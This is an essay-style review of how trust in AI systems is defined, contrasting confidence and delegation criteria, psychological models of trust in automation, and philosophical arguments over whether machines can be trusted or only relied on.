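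The confidence route can handle a case that is difficult for accounts based only on monitoring. The specialist's hospital requires a series of checks before he settles on a treatment, whatever he thinks of the system. Ferrario says the specialist's trust can still grow, because his confidence may grow while the checks stay the same. If trust were only the absence of checking, his trust could never rise above the level that hospital policy permits.

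This makes the account a mixture of the two criteria. A doctor who becomes more confident but keeps checking as before has gained trust according to both Ferrario and the confidence criterion, but he delegates no more than he did. The account also departs from the confidence criterion, because expected gain depends on stakes. The loan officer whose degree of trust was 0.684 expects to gain more when a failure costs 15 than when it costs 30. With equal monitoring, she would trust the model more when a failure costs less, although she expects the same performance from it.

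Ferrario also holds that "whenever there is reliance, there is also trust", if only a little. This is hard to reconcile with cases of reluctant reliance, such as the man who leaves his cat with a neighbour because nobody else has a key, though he expects the neighbour to forget about it. Ferrario could say that the man's trust is very low, but many people would say that he has none. Taddeo's scale at least allows for dealings without trust and for distrust. Ferrario acknowledges that the proposal still needs an account of how people form the probabilities behind their expected gains, and that nobody has yet tested the quantitative framework systematically.

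### Delegation under orders and out of carelessness

All these accounts connect trust with handing over a task, but people hand over tasks for many reasons. Suppose the bank orders its officers to approve every small loan that the model approves and forbids them to open the files. One officer thinks the model is bad but obeys because she wants to keep her job. She delegates without supervising, so if trust were simply that act, she would trust the model completely.

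Castelfranchi and Falcone can avoid this result because for them the act is only one part of trust. The officer lacks the good opinion of the model that trust also requires, and someone else decided to rely on it. If anyone at the bank trusts the model, it is more likely the manager who gave the order. Taddeo's definition also excludes the officer, since it requires that the trustor chooses to achieve her goal through the trustee and considers it trustworthy. Taddeo's equation does not exclude her, because it depends only on the officer's effort, which is zero, and so puts her trust at the maximum. Ferrario's account would put her trust somewhere in the middle, because the lack of monitoring raises it and her low confidence lowers it.

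When rules dictate what a person does, the delegation criterion works better if it is applied to what she is willing to do. Mayer and colleagues also define trust in terms of willingness, in their case the willingness to be vulnerable. The officer under orders is not willing to leave the model unsupervised, and would open the files if she could. The lung specialist might be willing to skip the checks his hospital requires, in which case he trusts the system even though he performs them.

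Taddeo's general definition of trust requires the trustor to consider the trustee trustworthy, so willingness to delegate is not enough. She compares two customers who each let their bank pay their bills automatically. One has read reviews, met an employee who made a good impression, and seen that the bank has paid every bill so far. The other picked a bank indiscriminately because he doesn't want to think about bills and would rather take a high risk than look into it. Taddeo counts both as trusting and says they differ in how they assess the bank. But the second customer seems not to have assessed it at all, and if he has no opinion about whether it is trustworthy, he does not fit her definition.

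The careless customer may believe without evidence that the bank is reliable, which Castelfranchi and Falcone call faith, or he may simply accept knowing too little about it. They would count both as over-confidence, but only the customer with faith has the positive beliefs about the bank that they consider necessary for trust.

A loan officer may also skip checks out of carelessness. On a Friday afternoon, she accepts the model's last twenty scores without opening a file because she wants to go home. She does so willingly and without being ordered to, but she would have accepted any other model's scores too. To exclude her, the delegation criterion has to require that she skips the checks *because* she expects the model to do the task. One could test this by telling her that the model has recently become much less accurate. If she had been relying on the model, she would start opening files,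 whereas if she only wanted to go home, she would leave as planned.

This requirement makes some confidence part of trust under the delegation criterion too. Confidence still isn't sufficient for trust, because an officer with the same confidence may reasonably keep opening the files when a failure means a loss of 30 instead of 15.

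## Psychological definitions, and cases where confidence and delegation part

Most experiments on trust in AI take their definition of trust from psychology. Psychologists have tried to distinguish what a person expects of someone, what she is willing to do because of that expectation, and what she does. The confidence criterion is about her expectations, and the delegation criterion is about her willingness and her actions.

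### Willingness to be vulnerable

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people who work together as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, based on the expectation that the person will do something that matters to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" them. If a supervisor trusts an employee with an important account, her trust is her willingness to let him handle it, based on her belief that he will do it well. Handing over the account is a separate step, which the paper calls risk taking in relationship. She risks losing the client only once she takes that step.

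Her trust depends partly on how she rates his ability, his benevolence towards her and his integrity. A skilled and honest employee who doesn't care what happens to her may not get the account. Her trust also depends on her propensity to trust people in general, which matters before she knows much about him. If he does well with the account, her opinion of him improves and she will trust him more next time.

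The words about monitoring mean that her willingness should not depend on being able to check on him, though she may still do so. Suppose he moves to an office in another city, where she can't see his work. If she would still let him run the account, she trusts him, even if she used to look in on him when he sat nearby. If she would take the account back, she was willing to be vulnerable only while she could limit the damage. Mayer and colleagues expected trust to matter more as companies introduced self-directed teams, where it has to replace supervision because managers can't observe everyone directly.

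Mayer and colleagues' model so far resembles the delegation criterion, but the two treat stakes differently. In the model, the supervisor hands over an account if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives. This risk excludes anything to do with the employee himself. She can therefore trust him equally with a small client and a large one, even if she hands over only the small one. By the delegation criterion, she trusts him with the small client but not the large one. The model can't predict how large a client would have to be for her to refuse, because neither trust nor risk has a unit.

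Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, interpret the model so that it comes closer to the delegation criterion. On their reading, the supervisor's willingness results from weighing her opinion of the employee against the risk, so it changes with the stakes. They call the opinion "perceived trustworthiness" and reserve "trust" for the willingness. This reading requires them to insert "perceived trustworthiness" in brackets after "trust" where Mayer and colleagues compare trust with risk. The resulting model is tidier, but probably not quite the one Mayer and colleagues had in mind.

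### An attitude towards automation

The other leading definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review for designers of automated systems. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when there is "uncertainty and vulnerability". They considered Mayer and colleagues' definition the most widely accepted, but did not want to define trust as a willingness. A busy operator may be willing to switch on an autopilot she has a low opinion of, and if that willingness counts as trust, researchers can't separate the effect of her trust from the effect of her workload.

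Lee and See's definition is the closer of the two to the confidence criterion, but it differs in three ways. It treats trust as an attitude, which includes feelings as well as expectations. The goals have to be the trustor's own, so the applicant who is sure that the bank's model will give him a low score does not trust it in Lee and See's sense. Trust also arises only if the trustor depends on the agent for something, whereas someone can be confident that a system will work as intended without having any use for it.

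Madsen and Gregor (2000) defined trust in computer programs that advise people. *DCNFIS* (Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues, 2023) quotes their definition, under which people trust such a program to the extent that they are "confident in, and willing to act on the basis of" its recommendations, actions and decisions. The definition combines a belief with a willingness to act, but does not explain what to conclude when the two diverge. In Bauhs and Cooke's experiment, people's confidence changed but their willingness to take advice hardly did, so whether their trust changed depends on which half of the definition counts for more.

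The definition also does not require delegation. A loan officer who reads the whole file, agrees with the model's recommendation and approves the loan is acting on that recommendation, even though she has supervised the model thoroughly.

### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See use a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to connect the various definitions. In it, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Suppose the officer has seen that 47 of the model's last 50 scores were right, and believes that it is usually accurate. She feels assured about it, an attitude that Lee and See call trust. She then forms an intention to decide next week's small loans by its scores alone. On Monday she approves them without opening the files, a behaviour that Lee and See call reliance.

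The model's actual accuracy will make no difference to her trust if she has no idea how accurate it is. If borrowers take two years to default, for example, she may not know how accurate this year's scores are.

Two officers with the same beliefs can also have different attitudes. In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, a theoretical paper from 2025, Alarcon and Capiola describe a bias called all-or-none thinking, in which a person believes that people should abandon a machine once it makes an error. An officer with this bias would give up on the model after seeing the three wrong scores, while her colleague would think that three errors in fifty was rather good. Attitudes can also depend on how software phrases its advice, even when the advice is equally good. Lee and See report that "You should definitely do this" tends to appeal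 to dominant users, while submissive users tend to prefer "Perhaps you should do this".

An officer with a favourable attitude may still not intend to rely on the model. Lee and See think her intention depends on her trust and on other attitudes, including how much risk she sees, how busy she feels, how much effort the system takes to use, and how confident she is in herself. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but stays on her usual road.

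Finally, a person may intend to rely on a system and fail to do so. A control-room operator may have no time to switch on an automatic controller that she trusts, or may set it up wrongly. A person may also rely on a system for a reason outside the chain, as the officer did when her bank ordered her to follow the model's scores. Nobody could have inferred from her behaviour what she thought of the model.

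### Operators who trusted themselves more

The best-known evidence on how self-confidence affects delegation comes from a simulated pasteurization plant, where operators could run parts of the process by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with the plant. Operators' trust in the automation, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers. In a 1994 paper, summarised by Visser and colleagues, Lee and Neville Moray reported that operators did not use the automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

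Because of this pattern, the two criteria can rank people in opposite orders. Suppose one operator rates her trust in a controller at 8 out of 10 and her own skill at 9, so she works by hand. Another rates the controller at 5 and himself at 3, so he switches it on. The first operator trusts the controller more by the confidence criterion, but only the second trusts it by the delegation criterion.

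The percentages cover trust, self-confidence and individual bias together, so they don't isolate the contribution of trust. Individual bias may have been important. In a conference paper, *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible. But when a disturbance spoiled their manual control, very few switched to automatic, and they kept working by hand even when it ended in a catastrophic failure of the simulated plant. If they had only been comparing the controller with themselves, one would expect their failures to have changed the comparison. Either their self-confidence survived the failures or they had some other preference for staying in control.

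An operator can also switch on an automatic controller and still watch every reading, so using a controller is different from leaving it unsupervised. The experiments show that people with a good opinion of a machine may not use it. This is strong evidence that confidence and reliance are different, but weaker evidence about when people stop checking.

### Four combinations

A person may have confidence in a system and delegate to it, do only one of these, or do neither. The table shows which of these cases each criterion counts as trust. The delegation criterion has two versions. In the first, a person trusts a system simply if she hands over the task without supervising it. In the second, she trusts it if she would be willing to do so because she expects the system to do the task. The second version allows for cases where orders, legal duties or carelessness determine whether she supervises.

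| Case | Confidence criterion | Delegation (act) | Delegation (willingness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and delegates | Trusts | Trusts | Trusts |
| Confident, but checks because the stakes are high | Trusts | Does not trust | Does not trust |
| Confident, but prefers her own work | Trusts | Does not trust | Does not trust |
| Confident, but has a legal duty to check | Trusts | Does not trust | Trusts, if she would otherwise skip the check |
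| Not confident, but delegates because of overload, orders or lack of an alternative | Does not trust | Trusts | Does not trust |
| Not confident and does not delegate | Does not trust | Does not trust | Does not trust |

When the stakes are high, it can make sense to check a model's output even when one is confident in it. Suppose a loan officer is 99 per cent sure that the model is right about each applicant. Reading a file costs $20 of her time and would reveal any mistake. If a mistake on a large loan costs the bank $9,000, skipping the file means an expected loss of $90, so she should read it. If a mistake on a small loan costs $500, the expected loss is only $5, so she should skip it. She would need to be about 99.8 per cent sure to justify skipping the large loan's file.

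The delegation criterion is more plausible here. If someone asked the officer whether she trusted the model with large loans, "No, I check those" would be a natural answer. Saying only that she doesn't trust the model would be misleading, because a listener would assume she thought it was bad. Naming the task avoids this. She trusts the model with small loans but not with large ones, though she has the same high opinion of its accuracy on both.

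Unlike the size of a loan, pride in one's own skill makes no difference to what would be entrusted. An experienced radiologist might think that an AI system reads scans very well but that she reads them slightly better, and therefore read them all herself. Both versions of the delegation criterion imply that she does not trust the system. That seems wrong, since nothing about the system stops her from delegating. If she hurt her eyes, she would hand it the scans that afternoon without worrying. When people say that a manager who redoes everybody's work can't trust anyone, they usually mean that he has a low opinion of the others, but the radiologist has a high opinion of the system.

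A legal duty to check is the easiest of these cases. If the law requires a doctor to confirm each of the system's diagnoses, her checking does not show whether she trusts the system. Only the version of the delegation criterion based on the act of delegating implies that she does not trust it, which is a good reason to prefer the version based on willingness to delegate.

Now suppose the radiologist has 200 scans to read by morning. She thinks the system misses too many tumours, but she lets it clear the scans it marks as normal because she can't read them all. A nurse in a remote clinic might use the same system because the nearest radiologist is a day's drive away. Both hand over a task without supervising it, and both expect some of the results to be wrong. They do not trust the system, as the confidence criterion implies, but they rely on it because having nothing to rely on would be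 worse.

Mayer and colleagues also recognise cooperation without trust, and list controls and a lack of alternatives among its causes. They argue that an employee can work with a colleague she does not trust if a powerful manager would punish him for any betrayal, because she then sees little risk. This explanation does not fit the nurse, who knows that her patients are very exposed to the system's mistakes. She lacks the willingness, since she would send the scans to a radiologist if she could.

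Every criterion classifies people who are neither confident nor delegating the same way, but this group can include both an officer who started this morning and has no opinion of the model yet, and a colleague who has seen it make several bad mistakes and watches for more. Visser and colleagues think researchers need a separate concept of distrust for people like the colleague. They draw on 1998 work by Lewicki and others, which treats trust and distrust as two dimensions. On this view, low trust is an absence of hope or confidence, while high distrust is the presence of suspicion and vigilance.

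On this two-dimensional view, a person can have high trust and high distrust at once, and will then pursue the opportunities in a relationship while monitoring its risks. This fairly describes the officer who relies on an accurate model and still reads the files on large loans, and we don't have to call her either trusting or untrusting. But Visser and colleagues concede that few researchers have tried to test the view, and that most work on it repeats common-sense assumptions. The officer's confidence and the stakes are also enough to explain why she checks, without this view.

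Research has also found people in these mixed cases. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, cites many situations in which people report trusting an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or because they see a high risk in using it. The review also describes newer evidence of the opposite. In one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI than in humans as a source of moral advice, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. The study is a preprint, and taking moral advice is very different from delegating a task. Still, the result is hard to explain if people's stated trust determines how much a system influences them.

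### Misuse and disuse

Whether a person trusts a system is a separate question from whether she should rely on it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms misuse and disuse for two failures in how people rely on automation. As Lee and See summarize them, misuse occurs when people rely on automation inappropriately, by unintentionally violating assumptions on which its performance depends, and disuse occurs when people reject what automation can do.

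The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is one of Lee and See's examples of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

Misuse and disuse are failures of behaviour. Lee and See call the corresponding errors of attitude overtrust and distrust. Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and distrust, as they use the word, is trust that falls short of them. Trust that matches the capabilities is well calibrated. Lee and See also want trust to have good resolution, meaning that it responds clearly to differences in capability. If the credit model's accuracy falls from 95 to 60 per cent in a recession and the officer's confidence falls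 only from 90 to 88, her trust has poor resolution, and she will overtrust the model for as long as the recession lasts.

Overtrust often causes misuse, and distrust often causes disuse. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, probably did trust their navigation system too much. But the mixed cases show that people can misuse or disuse a system even when their trust in it is accurate. The overloaded radiologist may know exactly how many tumours the system misses and still let it clear scans that someone ought to read. She needs fewer scans or more colleagues, because an explanation of the system's weaknesses would tell her nothing new. Similarly, an operator who keeps a plant under manual control until it fails may judge the automatic controller accurately but overestimate his own ability.

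Wisniewski and colleagues make the same point with their example of a driver. She is on her normal route and will probably arrive slightly early, but an outdated navigation system suggests local roads that may be jammed by the time she reaches them. She correctly judges the system to be mediocre, but if she underrates her own ability to find her way, she may follow it anyway and arrive late. Wisniewski and colleagues therefore define appropriate trust by whether a person should use the system, given what would happen with and without it, rather than by whether her opinion of the system is accurate. The drawback is that "inappropriate trust" no longer implies a mistake about the system, so a designer who hears that users have it won't know whether to change users' opinion of the system or of themselves.

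### Which definitions researchers use now

The two main definitions are still widely used. Wisniewski and colleagues found that researchers on trust in AI most often cite Mayer and colleagues' paper and Lee and See's for a definition. Two years later, Everett and colleagues found that psychologists still most commonly understand trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and named Lee and See's definition among the most cited for AI. Yeganejou and colleagues thought Lee and See's was the most common in research on explanations. Mayer and colleagues' definition had been more common in Bach and colleagues' small sample of studies of AI users, so the order may depend on which papers one counts.

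Researchers who adopt a definition often change what it applies to. *Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction* (Meske and Bunde, 2020) uses Mayer and colleagues' definition in a study of malaria detection, in which LIME marks the regions of a blood-cell image that counted for or against a diagnosis. Meske and Bunde allow the display of these regions to be either something that affects a doctor's trust in the AI system or the trustee, the thing the doctor trusts. Mayer and colleagues had restricted their definition to trustees whom people perceive as acting with a will of their own, and few doctors would perceive coloured patches on an image that way. Treating the display as a trustee is still useful, because a doctor could lose confidence in a diagnosis precisely because they are confident that the patches accurately show what the system used.

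Recent models mostly separate trust from the behaviour it may lead to. Alarcon and Capiola distinguish the antecedents of trust, trust itself and behaviour, and hold that attitudes other than trust also affect whether people use a system. Everett and colleagues similarly separate perceived trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can or should cleanly separate what people expect of a system from their trust in it. They accept that "trust" may refer to an assessment of a system, a willingness to rely on it or the behaviour, and ask researchers to make clear which they mean.

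Everett and colleagues also want definitions to cover more than performance. They distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether a system is reliable and capable, from moral trust, which concerns whether people see it as ethical and sincere. For instance, people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see the weapons as less moral than soldiers, even though the weapons could be more efficient. Someone might be quite sure that such a weapon would hit what its makers intended, yet refuse to let it choose a target. By the confidence criterion she would still trust it, at least if "as intended" means as its makers intended.

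## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers would say that neither delegation nor confidence amounts to trust. In their view, people can trust one another but can only rely on a machine, however confident they are in it and however little they supervise it.

Reliance doesn't require belief, since the man who left his cat with a neighbour he expected to forget was still relying on that neighbour. People can also rely on things other than people, and Ferrario's examples are a microwave door opening and the tide peaking at half past eight. On the usual view, trust is reliance plus some extra factor.

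The main evidence that trust involves more than reliance is which reactions are appropriate when things go wrong. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes an example by the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If Hawley trusts you to look after a precious vase and you carelessly break it, she may feel betrayed and demand an apology. If she relies on a shelf to support the vase and the shelf collapses, she will be disappointed, but it would be inappropriate for her to feel betrayed by the shelf. Many people get angry at machines without thinking that the machine owes them an apology.

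The same difference exists between people. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so regularly that his neighbours could use him as a clock. They relied on his habits but did not trust him to keep them. Baier observes in *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 article that began much of this debate, that if Kant had slept in one day, his neighbours might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down.

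### What trust might add to reliance

Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by the good will we expect from the other person. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers who have no other shop may keep buying there, and Baier says they can still rely on people they no longer trust. They may rely on new security guards to frighten poisoners away, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. They trust him only if they also count on him to want his customers unharmed. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as leaving oneself open to another person's ill will or indifference without expecting either.

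Even for Baier, being trustworthy takes more than good will. She analyses trust as entrusting, in which one person leaves something she values in another's care and gives him some discretion over how to look after it. He must understand the limits of what she has entrusted to him. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it.

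Richard Holton objected in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) that one can rely on a person's good will without trusting them. His example is a confidence trickster. A man who collects money door to door for an imaginary sick child relies on people's kindness towards him but doesn't trust them.

Holton thought the trickster lacks the participant stance, an idea he took from P. F. Strawson. Someone who takes this stance towards a person is ready to feel betrayed if that person lets them down and grateful if they don't. A trickster who is let down just tries the next house. Holton also argued that people can decide to trust without believing that the other person will come through, as when a student in a drama class lets herself fall backwards for the others to catch her. If he is right, trust does not require the expectation that the confidence criterion measures. The weakness of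 his proposal is that it uses readiness to feel betrayed to explain trust, so it does little to explain why it makes sense to feel betrayed by a friend but not by a shelf.

Russell Hardin instead based trust on the trustee's interests. In a passage of *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust, he says that I trust you because you value our relationship and want it to continue, which gives you a reason to take my interests into account. In his words, "You encapsulate my interests in your own interests." A bank might trust a software vendor in this way if the vendor hopes to keep it as a customer. On this account, Kant's neighbours could not trust him to pass at the usual hour, because he didn't have their interests in mind when he set out. But Hardin calls this only one of the most common reasons for thinking someone trustworthy. Baier points out that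 travellers in foreign cities trust strangers to give them honest directions, though they usually don't expect to meet again.

Hawley's own proposal, published in 2014, is that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet that commitment. They need not have any particular motive for meeting it. She imagines a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague who has come to rely on the leftovers. If the person is hungry one day and eats everything, the colleague has no right to feel betrayed, because the person never committed to feeding anyone. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) adopts a similar account for trust in politicians, whose motives citizens can rarely know.

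This account also explains distrust better than the others. The man with the cat does not distrust a stranger across town just because he doesn't rely on her to feed it. He would distrust her if she had promised to feed it and he made other arrangements anyway. However, Kelsall (2022) describes the criticism, which Hawley acknowledged, that being trustworthy seems to take more than being reliable. Many people think the difference is motive. A neighbour who feeds the cat only because she fears gossip keeps her commitment, yet it is odd to call her trustworthy.

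### The argument about AI

None of these accounts fits a credit-scoring model easily. The model has no good or ill will towards the loan officer, no interest in whether the bank renews its licence, and no commitments. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) turns this into a general argument against an expert group advising the European Commission, which had said in 2019 that people should establish a relationship of trust with AI. One can set out the argument in three steps:

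1. To trust something, as opposed to merely relying on it, one must rely on a motive it has, such as good will, or on its being answerable for what it does.
2. AI systems have no such motives and are not answerable for what they do.
3. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

What Ryan calls affective accounts of trust, such as Baier's, require a motive, and normative accounts require answerability. Rational accounts treat trust as a prediction about what another party will do. AI meets all their conditions, but Ryan says that they really describe reliance. *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* takes the same view of theories like Gambetta's.

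Joshua Hatherley reached the same conclusion for medicine in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020). He added that if patients have to rely on AI systems for medical decisions, patients and the people who treat them may trust each other less.

Ryan thinks that talk of trustworthy AI makes machines seem human, diminishes the value of trust between people and draws attention away from those responsible for a system. For example, if a bank tells a refused applicant that its model "turned out to be untrustworthy", he may forget to ask who bought the model and who decided not to test it on people like him.

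This conclusion is too strong, though. Trust is an attitude, and people can have an attitude towards something that doesn't deserve it. Someone who confides in a chatbot because she believes it cares about her is relying on the good will she thinks it has. She seems to trust it in Baier's sense, though mistakenly. The two premises support the weaker conclusion that an AI system can't be trustworthy in this sense and that nobody who understands it would trust it. Tallant takes a similar position on simpler objects in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*. He argues, against most of his colleagues, that people sometimes do trust a ladder to hold their weight, but he thinks they shouldn't.

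### Does trust need a motive or answerability?

Ferrario doubts that philosophers know enough about trust between people to rule out trust in machines. Every account has counterexamples. A small child trusts a parent in a dangerous situation without assessing the parent's abilities, which counts against rational accounts. Colleagues may trust one another because of their competence, with little regard for affection or morals, which counts against Baier's account. He therefore thinks that anyone who applies one of these accounts to AI has to justify the choice, including those who use it to deny that trust in AI is possible.

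This gives Ryan and Hatherley something to explain but does not refute them. They don't need to identify the extra factor if AI systems lack every plausible candidate. The case of the colleagues is a more serious challenge because it suggests that trust sometimes requires only competence. But a surgeon who seems to trust her anaesthetist only for his competence would feel let down if he wandered off during an operation, so she was presumably counting on his sense of duty too.

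Ramón Alvarado, in *What Kind of Trust Does AI Deserve, If Any?* (2023), accepts that AI deserves none of the trust we give to friends. But he thinks it can deserve epistemic trust, the trust we place in something as a source of knowledge, and only that kind, because people use AI systems to find things out. A loan officer who takes a score as good evidence about an applicant trusts the model in this way. Defenders of the strict view can reply that she relies on a thermometer in the same way, which makes the dispute largely about the word "trust". Even so, Alvarado's restriction would let the officer trust the model about how likely an applicant is to repay, but not about whether refusing him is fair.

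A more radical objection is that philosophers should not start from reliance when they define trust. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, develops from Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* the idea that the most fundamental kind of trust comes before any ability to form justified beliefs. We have it towards people, our senses, objects and our surroundings. Coliva considers it a basic stance that cannot be broken down into reliance plus good will or commitment. This is plausible for an infant learning about the world. It has less bearing on a bank choosing between two scoring models, since the bank can form beliefs about both and would be negligent not to.

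### Do AI systems lack what trust needs?

The claim that AI systems have no motives is very plausible for a credit-scoring model. Donati cites the philosopher Karen Jones's 2012 definition, under which a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what they are counting on her to do. A credit model clearly fails this test, because it computes the same score whether or not anyone will use it.

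Even some defenders of the strict view leave room for an artificial trustee. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ryan's argument concerns narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, and not a hypothetical system with the full range of human abilities. In a 1996 article summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Jones wrote that one can rely on machinery but trust only "agents, natural or artificial". She did not require human feelings, since she was willing to say that firms and government bodies have wills. But a firm's will is made up of the decisions of people, who can apologise and pay compensation, and it is not clear what in a machine could do the same.

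Mark Coeckelbergh's *Can We Trust Robots?* (2012) contrasts two approaches to trust. On the contractarian-individualist approach, separate individuals assess each other and then decide whether to trust. On the phenomenological-social approach, which Coeckelbergh favours, trust is already present in people's relationships, and they mostly discover it there rather than decide on it. He thinks robots are neither human nor mere tools. He also thinks it is a mistake to look inside a machine to determine whether it can be trusted, and that we can evaluate trust in robots partly by how they appear to us and what place they have in our lives.

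This describes the experience of living with a robot quite well. A patient who talks every day to a care robot with a friendly face does not treat it like a shelf. But the face would have the same effect on her if the robot neglected her. Coeckelbergh recommends adjusting both people's expectations and robots' appearance, which suggests that he sees this danger. Yet setting the right expectations requires knowing what the robot can do, and that depends on the robot rather than on people's relationship with it.

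Donati also thinks the comparison with shelves is too crude. A faulty self-driving car can kill its passengers, whereas a faulty thermostat just leaves a house cold, and she thinks our dealings with systems like the car have a moral side that "mere reliance" leaves out. She is surely right about that, but high stakes alone do not turn reliance into trust. It would make no sense to feel betrayed by a shelf, even one that could fall on a cot and kill a child.

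*Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* accepts that AI systems lack moral trustworthiness but argues that we don't need it from them. On its account, reliability is enough if it means consistent competence, which requires the system to have some ability to track its own performance. If that is right, users of AI lose very little by giving up the word "trust".

### Trust in the people behind a system

Most AI systems come from people who have motives and can answer for what they do. Fossa (2019), in *«I Don’t trust you, you faker!» On Trust, reliance, and artificial agency*, argues that a user's direct relationship with an artificial agent is one of reliance, but that the agent also mediates trust between users and the people who design, make, sell and deploy it.

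Suppose the vendor of the credit model has promised to tell the bank about every change to it. The vendor then changes the model without telling the bank, and for a month the scores are too high. The bank relied on the model and was disappointed by its scores, but it trusted the vendor and was betrayed. The bank's complaint makes sense only if it is directed at the people who caused the failure. Hawley's account fits this case well because the vendor made an explicit commitment.

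Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, would keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" on similar grounds. They treat trustworthiness as a property of a whole network, including the people who create a system and those who produce the information it uses, and apply the word to the system itself only by analogy. They quote Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that Ryan criticises, who wrote that "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". The network view has the practical advantage of directing regulators to how companies behave as well as how software performs. But it also makes it easy for a company to transfer trust in people to its product. Caltagirone and colleagues cite a warning by Laux and coauthors that the official emphasis on trustworthiness is strategic, intended to get people to use AI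 more.

It isn't obvious that anyone can trust a company either. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) says Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. Bennett disagrees. If Hawley was right, the bank can trust the vendor's chief engineer, who gave her word, but saying that it trusts the vendor adds nothing to saying that it relies on the vendor. Whether the bank trusts the vendor also depends on what the bank counts on. If it expects the vendor to report changes only because the contract sets a large penalty for silence, then by Baier's standard it is relying on the vendor's fear of losing money, just as the customers rely on the poisoner's fear of the guards.

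### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust objects in a sense that goes beyond relying on them. A person who trusts in this sense has stopped questioning whether something will perform its function. Nguyen does not deny that another kind of trust involves good will. A climber who trusts her rope has put its reliability out of her mind. A man who trusts his online calendar follows it without wondering whether it is right.

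Trust is easiest to distinguish from reliance when someone has no choice but to rely on something. Two climbers hang from identical ropes over the same drop. One is thinking about her next handhold, while the other can't stop thinking about a worn patch she noticed on her rope this morning. Both rely on their ropes, but only the first trusts hers.

In an essay for the New Statesman (2021), Nguyen describes a shopping list that he shares with his wife through Google Docs. He buys what is on it without asking himself why, and so trusts her thinking as much as his own, at least about shopping, and Google Docs as much as his own memory. People need to do this because they cannot think everything through for themselves. But he also calls this kind of trust dangerous, because it opens an unguarded channel into a person's mind. According to the introduction to the Prindle Institute's interview with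 Nguyen, the most obvious danger is that people put themselves at the mercy of large corporations without noticing.

Nguyen uses the same idea to explain why people say that things betray them. A person can feel betrayed by her hands when she can no longer control them, or by her memory, though neither has a will. He suggests that an object we trust unquestioningly has become part of how we think and act, so its failure feels like a failure within ourselves. Hawley could answer that the feeling is real but inappropriate, as it is with the shelf, because nobody could reasonably demand an apology from their hands. Nguyen's account explains the feeling better than it justifies it, and it shows that people call at least two things betrayal, only one of which involves blame.

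Unquestioning trust resembles delegation without supervision, and the two usually occur together, since a person who has stopped wondering about a system has little reason to check it. Taddeo's "trust and forget" is much the same attitude seen as a social problem. But each can occur without the other. A loan officer may work out that reading the files on small loans costs more than it saves, and decide those loans by a model's scores alone. She delegates without supervising because of what she expects from the model, but if she asks herself every Monday whether the scores are still any good, she does not trust it in Nguyen's sense. A doctor may confirm each of a system's diagnoses for years because the law requires it, without once seriously wondering whether a diagnosis is wrong. She trusts the system unquestioningly even though she supervises it, at least in form.

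Confidence also differs from the unquestioning attitude. An officer who puts the chance of a correct score at 99 per cent has considered whether the model might fail, while someone with the unquestioning attitude may have no figure in mind because they haven't considered the question.

### What this means for the two criteria

On the strict view, both criteria describe reliance rather than trust, because neither includes good will, commitment or a readiness to feel betrayed. The confidence criterion describes the expectation that can make reliance reasonable, and the delegation criterion describes reliance without checks. A philosopher who accepts this view would advise researchers to replace "trust" with "confidence" or "unsupervised reliance".

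The advice is reasonable, but it does not settle the disagreement between the two criteria. Whatever terms it uses, the bank still has to find out whether its officers' confidence in the model is accurate and, separately, decide which loans they can approve without opening the file. The strict view also gives no reason to favour either criterion, because a credit model has neither good will nor commitments whether or not anyone supervises it.

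Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on affects what one can sensibly ask of an explanation. An explanation that researchers offer "for trust" could help people rely on a system soundly. A list of the factors behind a score does this if it lets the officer notice that the model has ignored an applicant's new job, so that she follows the score when it is right and her own judgement when it is wrong. The test of such an explanation is whether her decisions improve, not whether she feels warmly towards the model.

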